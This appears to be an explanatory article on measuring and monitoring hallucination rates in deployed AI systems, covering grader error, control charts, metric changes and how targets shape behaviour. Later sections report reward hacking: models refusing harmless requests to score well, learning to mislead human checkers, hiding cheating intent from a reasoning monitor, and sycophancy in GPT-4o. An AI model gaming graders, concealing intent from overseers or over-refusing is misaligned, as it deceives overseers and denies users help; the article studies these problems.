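The system has become much worse, yet the corrected rate has fallen slightly. Prediction-powered inference with old labels would fail in the same way. New human labels would reveal the change that the grader missed.

Real graders do vary this much. In the study of recommendations, the grader's error rate was 2.3% for films, 7.5% for Yelp listings and 21.8% for Amazon products. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the scores separately for groups such as short and long responses, then combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another estimator, with a version for graders whose accuracy varies. These methods help if the grader catches a reasonable share of the errors in every group, but they can't correct the score for a group in which it catches none.

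To find out what a grader misses, people have to read outputs that it passed. Reading the outputs it flagged shows how many of the flags were wrong. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, did the second kind of audit on a system that answers questions about heart disease. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers, and GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against the guidelines. The researchers audited all 606 claims that the checker flagged on its first pass. Of these, 284 were hallucinations, 235 were the checker's mistakes, and the rest came from other sources or other editions of the guidelines.

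A clinician who did not know the checker's verdicts also reviewed 100 claims it had accepted. Masimov and colleagues estimated from this review that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with an interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Because most claims are accepted, even a low error rate among them can add up to many missed hallucinations. If a checker like this flagged 50 of 1,000 claims and half of the flags were right, it would have found 25 hallucinations and missed about 30 among the other 950. Given the interval, it could have missed as few as 7 or as many as 64. The true rate would be between about 3% and 9%, and only reading more accepted claims could remove most of that uncertainty.

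The checker missed some hallucinations by chance. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the true hallucinations, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Other errors get past every grader. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) planted hallucinations in computer code, such as calls to invented functions, and defined a "fool rate" as the share of three grading models that accepted each one. They used it to choose training examples, but an operator could use it to look for the kinds of errors that graders miss. Running the grader again, or adding two more, would not catch errors with a fool rate of 100%.

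### The food-ordering agent

The critics' most striking example is a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the agent's automated checks with human review of the same conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations, the operational gate, which decides whether a conversation counts as a failure, flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects.

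The agent's defects included invented statistics, items in the cart that the customer had not ordered, and orders that would not go through after the customer had confirmed them. The first two are hallucinations and the third is an ordinary malfunction, so not all 23 defects are hallucinations. A reviewer has to compare several messages to see many of them. In one test, the customer asked for a total, then asked two questions about caffeine, and then said "just confirm my order", so a grader has to remember which order that was to judge the reply.

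The system's language-model grader, which scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, mostly detected these problems. It could also add a note about a suspected bug, and did so for 125 conversations in a set of 220. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and the grader filed 113 of them under brand voice because it had no category for such problems. The notes had no effect on the gate because nobody had connected the two. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules.

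So the zero shows how a monitoring system can report a perfect score while its own grader is writing down problems. It provides very little evidence about how well language models can grade. The grader's notes can't be used as a defect rate either, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure the grader's specificity.

A program generated the study's test conversations, and it favoured complicated ones, such as those involving large groups, dietary restrictions and cancellations, in which the gate was likely to do badly. Real conversations would probably contain more of the simple errors that automated checks can catch. Only one analyst confirmed the 23 defects. The samples are also small. The gate caught none of the 23, but its true sensitivity to such defects could be as high as 14%. In another batch it caught two of nine recurring problems, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere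 from 6% to 55%.

No formula can recover a true error rate from zero flags. When the apparent rate is 0, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is specificity − 1, which is zero or negative, so the corrected rate can never be above zero. If the gate isn't connected to quality at all, its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%, so J is 0 and the formula gives 0 divided by 0. An undefined result is correct in a way, because such a gate would report zero flags whether 1% or 90% of the conversations were defective.

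Zero flags can put an upper limit on the true error rate only if human labels have already established the grader's sensitivity, the share of errors it catches. If its sensitivity is known to be 80%, no flags in 100 conversations means that the true rate is probably below 3.7%. With a sensitivity of 10%, the limit would be about 30%, and with a sensitivity of 0% there is no limit.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute for one system

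The operator first puts a few dozen known hallucinations of different kinds into a copy of the monitoring system and checks whether the reported rate rises. This test would have exposed the flaw in the food-ordering gate in an afternoon. It also shows which kinds of error the grader never flags. However, planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, so the share the grader catches can't be used as its sensitivity when correcting the reported rate.

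Next, people have to label a random sample of real outputs, including those the grader passed, using the whole conversation and the source documents. They should not see the grader's verdict. In the study of recommendations, the labelling form displayed the verdict, which the researchers acknowledge would pull the labels towards the grader's opinion. A second reviewer also matters because reviewers can disagree. When two annotators independently read 80 of the food-ordering conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and both flagged 8 of the same conversations.

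The operator can use these labels to calculate sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals, for each model and main type of question. It should also sort the missed hallucinations by kind. If they are similar to the ones the grader caught, a correction is reasonable. If most involve earlier messages or private documents, the operator should audit those conversations by hand and report their hallucination rate separately.

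The decisive test of a correction is to compare its estimate with an audit it hasn't used. The operator uses this month's calibration sample to correct next month's score, then has people label a new random sample of next month's answers and compares the two error rates. Both samples must be large enough to distinguish a failed correction from chance. Suppose the corrected rate is 4% and an audit of 1,000 new answers finds 6%. That gap could easily be chance if the calibration sample had 500 labels, but it would be good evidence that the correction had failed if the sample had 5,000. If the two rates agree for several months, including at least one change of model, the correction works for that system, and the operator can audit less often and rely on the corrected score in between.

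## Is a change in the measured rate a real change?

Suppose the measured hallucination rate of a bank's assistant rose from 3% in February to 4.5% in March. The assistant may have become less accurate, perhaps because of a new model or a fault in its document search. The rate could also have risen because customers asked harder questions, because the bank changed its grader or its definition of an error, or because March's sample happened to contain more bad answers. Correcting the rate for the grader's mistakes doesn't show which of these happened, because even a perfectly measured rate depends on what customers ask.

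### Changes in the traffic mix

The bank's customers ask three types of question, and the assistant is exactly as accurate on each type in March as in February. But many customers fill in their tax returns in March.

| Question type | Error rate in both months | Share of questions in February | Share of questions in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1% | 60% | 50% |
| Fees | 4% | 30% | 25% |
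| Tax | 12% | 10% | 25% |

The overall rates are:

February: 0.60 × 1% + 0.30 × 4% + 0.10 × 12% = 3.0%

March: 0.50 × 1% + 0.25 × 4% + 0.25 × 12% = 4.5%

To remove the effect of the mix, the bank multiplies March's error rates by February's shares and adds the results, which gives 3.0% again. Epidemiologists use the same method, direct standardisation, to compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations.

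A change in the mix of questions can also hide an improvement. If engineers had cut the error rate on tax questions to 9% in March, the overall rate would still have risen, to 3.75%, while the adjusted rate would have fallen to 2.7%. The bank needs both figures, because the unadjusted rate measures what share of March's answers were wrong, while the adjusted rate is the better guide to whether the assistant changed.

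The adjustment works only if the questions within each type stay about as hard from month to month. If customers asked about filing deadlines in February and capital gains in March, the error rate on tax questions could rise without any change in the assistant. Narrower types reduce this problem but leave fewer graded answers in each. A type of question that nobody asked in February has no February share, so the bank has to report it separately or choose a new fixed mix and recalculate the earlier months.

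The software that sorts the questions also has to stay the same. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report on GPT-5.2, describes a model that picks out prompts on five subjects, including law, finance and news. If an operator replaced such a classifier, the measured mix of subjects could change even if users asked the same questions as before. To check, the operator would need to sort some old questions with the new classifier.

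### Control charts

A control chart shows whether a day's rate is further from the usual rate than chance would normally put it. The physicist Walter Shewhart developed the method in the 1920s for factory production. The operator plots the rate each day and draws limits three standard deviations above and below the usual level. With a usual rate (p) of 3% and 2,000 graded responses a day (n), the limits are:

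p ± 3 × √[p(1 − p)/n] = 3% ± 3 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000) = 3% ± 1.1 points

The limits are therefore about 1.9% and 4.1%. On a typical day the grader flags about 60 responses, and anything from 38 to 82 is within the limits. If nothing has changed, the daily rate will fall outside the limits about once a year. A rate below the lower limit also needs investigating, because the grader may have stopped working.

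The chart is good at detecting large jumps. If the true rate rose to 5%, the measured rate would cross the upper limit on the first day 96% of the time. If the true rate rose to only 3.5%, the measured rate would cross the limit on about 6% of days, so detection would take about 17 days on average, and more than a month in about one case in six. In 17 days, an assistant that gives 100,000 answers a day would give 8,500 more wrong answers than usual. Grading 10,000 responses a day would cut the average detection time to about two days.

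These limits assume that the true rate stays the same from day to day unless the system changes. In practice, it may differ between weekdays and weekends. For many kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI found more variation from week to week within one deployment than between models. If the bank's true rate typically varied by 0.3 points from day to day, the chart would give a false alarm about every eight weeks. The bank can avoid this by plotting the mix-adjusted rate and basing the limits on the variation it saw during a stable period.

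### Detecting small shifts sooner

A control chart judges each day separately, so ten slightly bad days in a row may never trigger an alarm. A cumulative-sum chart adds up the daily excesses. To look for a rise from 3% to 3.5%, the operator picks a reference value halfway between the 60 flags expected at 3% and the 70 expected at 3.5%, then updates a running total each day:

new total = old total + today's flags − 65 (or 0, if the result is negative)

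At the usual rate the total keeps falling back to 0, because most days have fewer than 65 flags. After a rise to 3.5%, it grows by about five a day. If the operator sets the alarm to go off when the total passes 30, a typical week after the rise might look like this:

| Day | Flagged responses | Difference from 65 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | +7 | 7 |
| 2 | 66 | +1 | 8 |
| 3 | 75 | +10 | 18 |
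| 4 | 61 | −4 | 14 |
| 5 | 74 | +9 | 23 |
| 6 | 71 | +6 | 29 |
| 7 | 70 | +5 | 34 |

None of these days comes close to the 83 flags needed to cross the control chart's upper limit, but the cumulative-sum chart's running total triggers an alarm on day 7. The cumulative-sum chart takes about that long on average to detect a rise of this size, compared with 17 days for the control chart, and its false alarms are no more frequent. The control chart is still better for large jumps. If the rate rose to 5%, the cumulative-sum chart would detect it on the first day only about two thirds of the time. It makes sense to run both charts, with a second running total to detect falls.

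Running an ordinary significance test every day produces too many false alarms. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If each test uses only that day's data, the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Testing all the data collected so far raises the chance less, because successive tests share data, but ten evenly spaced tests still raise it from 5% to about 19%.

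Testing repeatedly as responses are graded raises the chance of a false alarm. The operator can avoid this by deciding in advance how many responses to grade and testing once, or by using a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence at each test to allow for the others. Testing many subjects separately on the same day creates the same problem, as with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Two sets of figures for GPT-5

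A change in how a company measures errors can move the rate by much more than any of these shifts. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, puts GPT-5 Thinking's rate of incorrect claims at 4.5% and its rate of responses with a major error at 4.8%. That December, OpenAI measured the model again to compare it with GPT-5.2. In an article for the website AIGazine, Lyubimova gives the new results as 1.1% of claims, down by about three quarters, and 7.3% of responses, up by about half.

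OpenAI's own text only partly confirms the later figures. Its December card presents the results as charts and describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the announcement published the same day, reports that 91.2% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's answers had no errors when the model could search the web. The remaining 8.8% matches Lyubimova's figure for that model. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the announcement implies 6.1% and Lyubimova gives 5.8%, perhaps because OpenAI used maximum reasoning effort for the announcement. Lyubimova's figures therefore look broadly reliable, but neither OpenAI text states the 1.1% or 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking.

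The December procedure again used representative ChatGPT prompts and a grader with web access. However, OpenAI says in the December card that its figures for older models come from their latest versions, so the GPT-5 Thinking tested in December may have differed slightly from the one tested in August. OpenAI defined an incorrect claim in August as one with a major or minor error, but in December it mentioned only "a factual error". It doesn't state whether the prompts, grading model or rules for splitting responses into claims were the same.

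In August, responses averaged 7.2 correct claims and 4.5% of claims were incorrect, or about 34 incorrect claims per 100 responses. If responses in December still contained about 7.5 claims each, a 1.1% error rate would mean only about eight incorrect claims per 100 responses. But 7.3% of December responses had a major error, so nearly every incorrect claim would have to be major and in a different response, and minor errors would have to be almost absent from the count.

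It seems more likely that the December grader counted more claims per response, either because it split answers into smaller claims or because the answers were longer. With 31 claims per response, a 1.1% error rate would again give 34 incorrect claims per 100 responses. In that case, most of the apparent improvement would come from the higher claim count.

Comparing August's figures for GPT-5 Thinking with December's for GPT-5.2 Thinking would be a serious mistake:

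| Comparison | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking in August with GPT-5.2 Thinking in December | 4.5% to 0.8% (down 82%) | 4.8% to 5.8% (up 21%) |
| Both models in December | 1.1% to 0.8% (down 27%) | 7.3% to 5.8% (down 21%) |

In the first row, the new model looks far better in one column and clearly worse in the other. The second row is the fair comparison, and it shows a moderate improvement on both measures.

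techboyis' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article, gives a third set of numbers, with "average" hallucination rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The 12.7% matches the share of GPT-5.1's answers that OpenAI found to contain errors without web search, so these are probably response-level rates for models working from memory. GPT-5.1 was more accurate than GPT-5 by that measure but less accurate with web access (8.8% against 7.3%), so a trend line that mixed the two settings would be meaningless.

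In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its latest scores for disallowed content with scores from earlier reports, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. The same reasons apply to comparisons of hallucination rates.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a drop in scores that may have come largely from the graders. The scores measured how well a monitor could detect misconduct from a model's written reasoning, and they fell sharply on two groups of tests. After reading the examples, staff concluded that much of the drop might reflect mismatches between what the monitor flagged and what a second grader counted as misconduct. OpenAI decided to leave both groups out of future reports until it had improved the tests.

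### Changing a grader without losing the trend

An operator that wants to replace its grader can first run the old and new ones on the same stored responses. Suppose that out of 5,000 responses, the old grader flags 150 (3.0%) and the new one flags 210 (4.2%), with 120 responses flagged by both. The new grader therefore adds 1.2 points to the measured rate, give or take 0.4. If each grader had labelled a different set of 5,000 responses, the margin of error would have been about 0.7 points, because the two sets would also have differed by chance.

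Suppose the dashboard shows a rate of 3.0% in the last month with the old grader and 4.4% in the first month with the new one. About 1.2 points of the 1.4-point rise come from the change of grader, and the remaining 0.2 could easily be chance. People should also read the 120 responses that only one grader flagged, to see whether the new grader is catching real errors that the old one missed or is just stricter.

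The operator shouldn't keep subtracting 1.2 points from every later figure, because the gap between the graders will change with the questions and with the model's style. Running both graders on live traffic for a few weeks shows how stable the gap is. If it is stable, the operator can mark a break in the chart and start a new series. The operator can also regrade stored responses from earlier months to extend the new series backwards.

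Long answers tend to score better on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, so OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length. OpenAI reports that from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the original score rose from 63.1 to 64.2 while the adjusted score fell from 57.7 to 50.9. Together, the two scores show that GPT-5.1 gained a little by writing much longer answers. A reader who had only the original score for GPT-5 and the adjusted score for GPT-5.1 would have seen a fall of 12 points.

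A grader can also change without the operator's knowledge if a supplier updates the model behind it. Regrading the same few hundred stored responses every week would reveal this, since their flag rate should stay about the same if the grader hasn't changed. If the grader searches the web, the operator also needs to store the pages it found, because changes to those pages could shift the flag rate too.

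All of this requires a record, kept with each figure on the dashboard, of the versions of the model, its system prompt, the document collection, the grader and its instructions, and the rules for sampling and for splitting claims. When the rate changes, the team can see what else changed that day.

### Faults that standard tests missed

A system can change even when its measured rate stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three infrastructure faults that reduced the quality of its Claude models for several weeks. The company's standard evaluations did not show the decline.

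The first fault began on 5 August, sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first.

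The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. The other sometimes made the software drop the most probable next word as the model wrote.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not start investigating until late August. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the rise with a change made to the servers that day.

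Anthropic published no hallucination rate for this period, so the case shows only a general loss of quality. But a fault of this kind could go undetected in a hallucination rate. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers and the error rate on those requests jumped from 3% to 20%, the overall rate would rise only to 3.14%, and the control chart described above would take about 200 days on average to cross its upper limit.

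Breaking the rate down by server would reveal the fault much sooner. The daily sample of 2,000 would include about 16 responses from the affected servers. After a week, there would be about 112 of these responses, of which about 22 would be wrong instead of the usual three. The operator can do this only if it records which server produced each response.

Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations, which it planned to run continuously on the systems that serve customers. Testing on live systems matters for any operator that uses fixed test questions, because questions sent to a separate test server can't detect a fault in how the live system directs its traffic. User reports of bad answers had also helped Anthropic isolate the faults, and it asked users to keep sending them.

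### A comparison that would show a real change

A randomised comparison gives the best evidence of whether a new version is more accurate or less accurate than the old one. The operator randomly assigns users to the old or new version over the same period, so that both groups ask a similar mix of questions, and scores all answers with the same version of the grader. Before releasing GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI used traffic from such a test and found the model deceptive in 1.6% of cases, significantly less often than GPT-5.1. The deceptive category included fabricated facts and citations, but not honest mistakes.

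The operator should fix the sample size in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 3% and 3.5% with a test at the 5% level, the operator needs to grade about 20,000 responses from each version. For a difference between 3% and 5%, about 1,500 from each are enough.

Human reviewers also need to label a random sample of responses from each version without knowing which version produced them, because the grader may make different mistakes on each. If the reviewers' labels show a difference in the same direction that is too large to be chance, the operator can be fairly confident that accuracy on those questions differs between the two versions.

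Randomisation doesn't help when the rate moves unexpectedly and nobody kept the old version running. The bank in the first example could instead run a random sample of February's questions through March's assistant, using the live servers and current documents. It would then grade February's stored answers and the new ones with the same grader, checking each answer against the facts that applied when the assistant gave it. If both sets have an error rate of about 3%, the assistant has probably not got worse, and the bank should look at March's questions or at its grader. If the new answers are wrong 4.5% of the time, something in the system has changed. The bank can then undo recent changes one at a time, and if undoing one returns the rate to 3%, that change is probably the cause.

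## How targets change the behaviour of models and people

Many managers who can see a hallucination rate will set a target for lowering it, such as getting below 5% of answers by the end of the year. Engineers can meet the target by making the system more accurate, but also by having it decline hard questions, counting fewer things as errors or grading easier conversations. Developers have the same problem when they train a model to score well with an automated grader, because training strengthens any behaviour that raises the score.

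### Goodhart's and Campbell's arguments

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, described in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975) how economists had found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. Officials hoped to use this relationship to control the money supply. After new rules in 1971 let banks compete more freely, the money supply grew much faster than this relationship predicted. Goodhart concluded that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its better-known wording in 1997, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

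Suppose customers were more satisfied with a company's past models that had lower hallucination rates, because those models could answer more questions correctly. If the company now rewards its engineers for a low rate, they may lower it by making the model decline more questions, and a lower rate will no longer go with higher satisfaction.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a number influences decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to distort the work it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, a company whose pay depended on pupils' test results taught them the answers to questions from the test. In another, police under pressure to reduce crime left some crimes out of their records and classified others as less serious.

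Campbell's argument goes further than Goodhart's because it includes harm to the work being measured. Pupils who spend their lessons memorising test answers get misleading scores, and they also learn less. Campbell still thought test scores could be good indicators of achievement when teachers were aiming at general competence.

### Should the rate be a target?

tianpan.co's *Why Hallucination Rate Is the Wrong Primary Metric for Production LLM Systems*, an article on a personal website, makes the case against. A customer service assistant with an 8% rate may be harmless if its errors are scattered, or disastrous if they concentrate in answers about bills and refunds. The article recommends tracking whether the system completed the user's task, whether its citations support its claims and how often users edit or bypass its work, with the hallucination rate as a secondary signal.

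The point about severity is right, but one of the article's main examples works against it. An agent that reports booking a flight when no reservation exists has failed the task, whatever its hallucination score. However, that false report is a hallucination under the broad definition, so the example supports counting more kinds of false statement more than it supports giving the hallucination rate less weight. The article also does not compare teams that used different metrics.

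People who favour a visible target can point to better evidence, although it comes from hospitals. From 2001 the English health service set maximum waiting times, published each hospital's results and threatened to dismiss managers who missed the targets. Scotland had a similar health service but did not adopt this regime. Propper, Sutton and colleagues compared the two in *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008) and found that the share of patients with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland. In a 2010 follow-up, they found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work or sent patients home in worse health.

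OpenAI also assumes that targets strongly affect behaviour when it blames popular benchmarks for hallucinations. It argues that developers build models to do well on the main benchmarks, most of which count only correct answers. It thinks a few separate hallucination tests won't make much difference while hundreds of better-known tests reward guessing. If that is correct, changing how the main benchmarks are scored should change the models.

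### Declining more questions

A system can lower its hallucination rate by abstaining more often. In the log of 1,000 questions, it answered 800 and got 60 wrong, a rate of 7.5% among answers. Suppose engineers make it more cautious, and it now declines 100 of those 800 questions, including 20 it had answered wrongly. The rate falls to 5.7% (40 of 700 answers), but users also lose 80 correct answers.

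| Per 1,000 questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 740 | 660 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 |
| Abstentions | 200 | 300 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The change removes four correct answers for every wrong one, so it is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. This is probably the case for questions about drug doses, but probably not for questions about a shop's opening hours.

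The fall in the rate shows that the system was reasonably good at declining questions it would have answered wrongly. If it had declined 100 questions at random, it would have removed 7 or 8 wrong answers and the rate would have stayed at about 7.5%. A team can check this by having the system answer a sample of the declined questions in a test and counting the wrong answers.

Training can make a model refuse too often. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that work with images and text, describes "decision hacking", in which a model exploits lopsided rewards by refusing harmless or ambiguous requests. If a wrong answer loses many points and a needless refusal loses few, refusing is often the safest way to score well.

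### Guessing when only accuracy counts

Scores that count only correct answers encourage models to guess. OpenAI gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while saying "I don't know" always scores zero, so the model scores higher on average by guessing.

The two models whose abstention rates differed so widely, gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, show how misleading an accuracy score can be. OpenAI reports these results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

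| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 52% | 1% |
| Correct answers | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | 26% | 75% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini slightly above gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The share of questions o4-mini answered was 51 percentage points higher, but the share it got right was only 2 points higher, so almost all of its extra answers were wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini was still guessing a lot, since 54% of the answers it gave were wrong.

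OpenAI's proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers more than abstentions. In the research paper behind its article, Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each test. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is:

expected score = c × 1 − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

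Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means that:

c/(1 − c) > t/(1 − t)

Both sides are odds, and odds rise with probability, so the condition holds exactly when c is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. At the 90% threshold, a model that is 80% sure should abstain, because its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.

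The same formula explains the trade-off in the log. The system would have been right on 80% of the 100 extra questions it declined. At a threshold of 80%, a wrong answer loses 4 points, which is the break-even penalty for those questions.

The formula only helps when a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 95% would keep answering at a threshold of 90% and lose an average of 2 points per answer. The formula would at least penalise the model for overconfidence, which an accuracy score does not.

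### AA-Omniscience and its effects

The main score of the AA-Omniscience benchmark uses the simplest version of this idea. Jackson and colleagues give a model 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, then put the result on a scale from −100 to 100. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, so a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

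The hallucination rate from the same benchmark is a worse target than the net score, because tiny models can have the lowest rates. In September 2026 the lowest rate belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, and Jackson and colleagues put it at 1%. The net score at least gives a model no credit for declining every question.

In the latest results from Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with 79% of its answers correct. The gap between these figures implies that about 12% were wrong and that its hallucination rate was about 57%. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to it in accuracy. Google's models reflect a different strategy, with fewer correct answers but lower hallucination rates. According to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Gemini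 4 Carbon got 58% right with a hallucination rate of 11%, and the earlier Gemini 4 Argon got 48% right with a rate of 4%.

Anyone using the rate as a target would have rejected Carbon as a step backwards, since its rate was nearly three times Argon's. In fact it gave 10 more correct answers per 100 questions and only two or three more wrong ones. The choice between these models depends heavily on the penalty, as this calculation from the published figures shows:

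| Model | Correct | Wrong (approximate) | Net score, losing 1 point per error | Score if each error lost 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.6% | 54 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2.1% | 46 | 29 |

The order reverses with the larger penalty. The last column is a slightly unfair comparison, because Claude Fable 5.2 might have abstained more if the test had penalised errors that heavily. But a hospital choosing a model for unsupervised use would be right to care about that column.

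The benchmark's short history gives some support to the view that visible scores drive improvement. When Jackson and colleagues launched it in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero and the best had 4.8. By September 2026 the best score on the original questions was 44. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had given wrong answers to about 40% of the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate on the original questions, so Argon gave wrong answers to only about 7.5%. Google had removed most of the errors at a cost of about six points of accuracy, since Artificial Analysis had listed the older model at 56% in April. (Argon's lower rate of 4% comes from a revised set of questions, so it isn't evidence of a further improvement.)

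This was a large and useful change, but nothing shows that the benchmark caused it. Models improved at almost everything during those months, and customers were complaining about hallucinations regardless of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 43, against Argon's 42, but when it lacked the right answer it still gave a wrong one about half the time instead of abstaining. A developer can therefore raise a model's score without making the model much more likely to abstain.

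### Shorter, vaguer and less relevant answers

A model can also avoid errors by saying less. If it makes one safe claim instead of 20, a grader has much less to find fault with. The model can also replace a fact with a statement too vague to be false, such as "fees may apply" instead of the actual fee.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta using VeriScore, an automated grader that checks each claim in an answer against web search results. The model wrote several answers to each question, and the training made answers with above-average scores more likely. When the score was the share of claims that the grader confirmed, the model learned to write much shorter, less detailed answers.

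Adding a reward for detail created a new problem. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that specific details about his work weren't readily available, and then gave a long list of facts about immigration law. Wildes is best known for preventing John Lennon's deportation. The answer scored well for both accuracy and detail, but it was nearly useless because it said so little about Wildes.

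Chen and colleagues therefore combined three rewards:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

Here T is the number of claims and F is the number that the grader confirms. The first term rewards accuracy. The second rewards detail, but the logarithm makes each additional claim worth less, so going from 9 confirmed claims to 19 earns as much as going from 19 to 39. The third depends on whether a language model judges the answer to be better than the one the model being trained would have given before training. The weights λ and μ determine how much detail and relevance count.

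With this reward, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six tests, while answers contained 23% more correct facts and a language-model judge rated them at least as helpful. This is good evidence that training against a grader can work if the reward also covers qualities that might otherwise get worse. The evidence on accuracy is a little weaker than it looks, because Chen and colleagues trained with their own faster version of VeriScore and tested with the original. Both check claims in much the same way and could make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues call this test only partial evidence that the model had not learned to exploit one grader.

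*Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) reports the same bias towards short answers. Models that answer questions about images became briefer during training, often at the expense of correctness. The researchers then penalised wrong answers that were shorter than the shortest correct answer to the same question. Answer lengths stabilised and accuracy kept improving. The design is sensible because it never penalises a correct answer for being short.

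### Learning what a grader misses

A reward for accurate, detailed and relevant answers still depends on how the grader judges them. If the grader checks dates and names but not whether an answer contradicts the user's earlier messages, training won't remove those contradictions and may increase them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of training methods based on human preferences, describes models that become repetitive, wordy or exaggerated in style because such answers score well, even though people judge them poorly.

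*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* describes an extreme experiment in which a score rose much more than the skill it was supposed to represent. The researchers rewarded a model for putting its answers about charts in the required format, whether or not they were right. Its reward rose to 4.7 times the original level, but its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. A sensible developer would not use that reward alone, but any grader that responds partly to style will produce a weaker version of this effect.

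Human graders also miss errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to check the answers. The training made the models better at persuading people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. On questions about long passages of text, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1%.

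In 2025, OpenAI researchers found a related problem after penalising a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model often kept cheating but stopped writing down the intention. Training a model against a grader that checks its reasoning for fabricated facts could likewise lower the measured hallucination rate while making the model less honest.

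### User ratings and GPT-4o

The best-documented case in a widely used product involved user ratings, which developers sometimes treat as a measure of quality. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

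In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. It also had evidence that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

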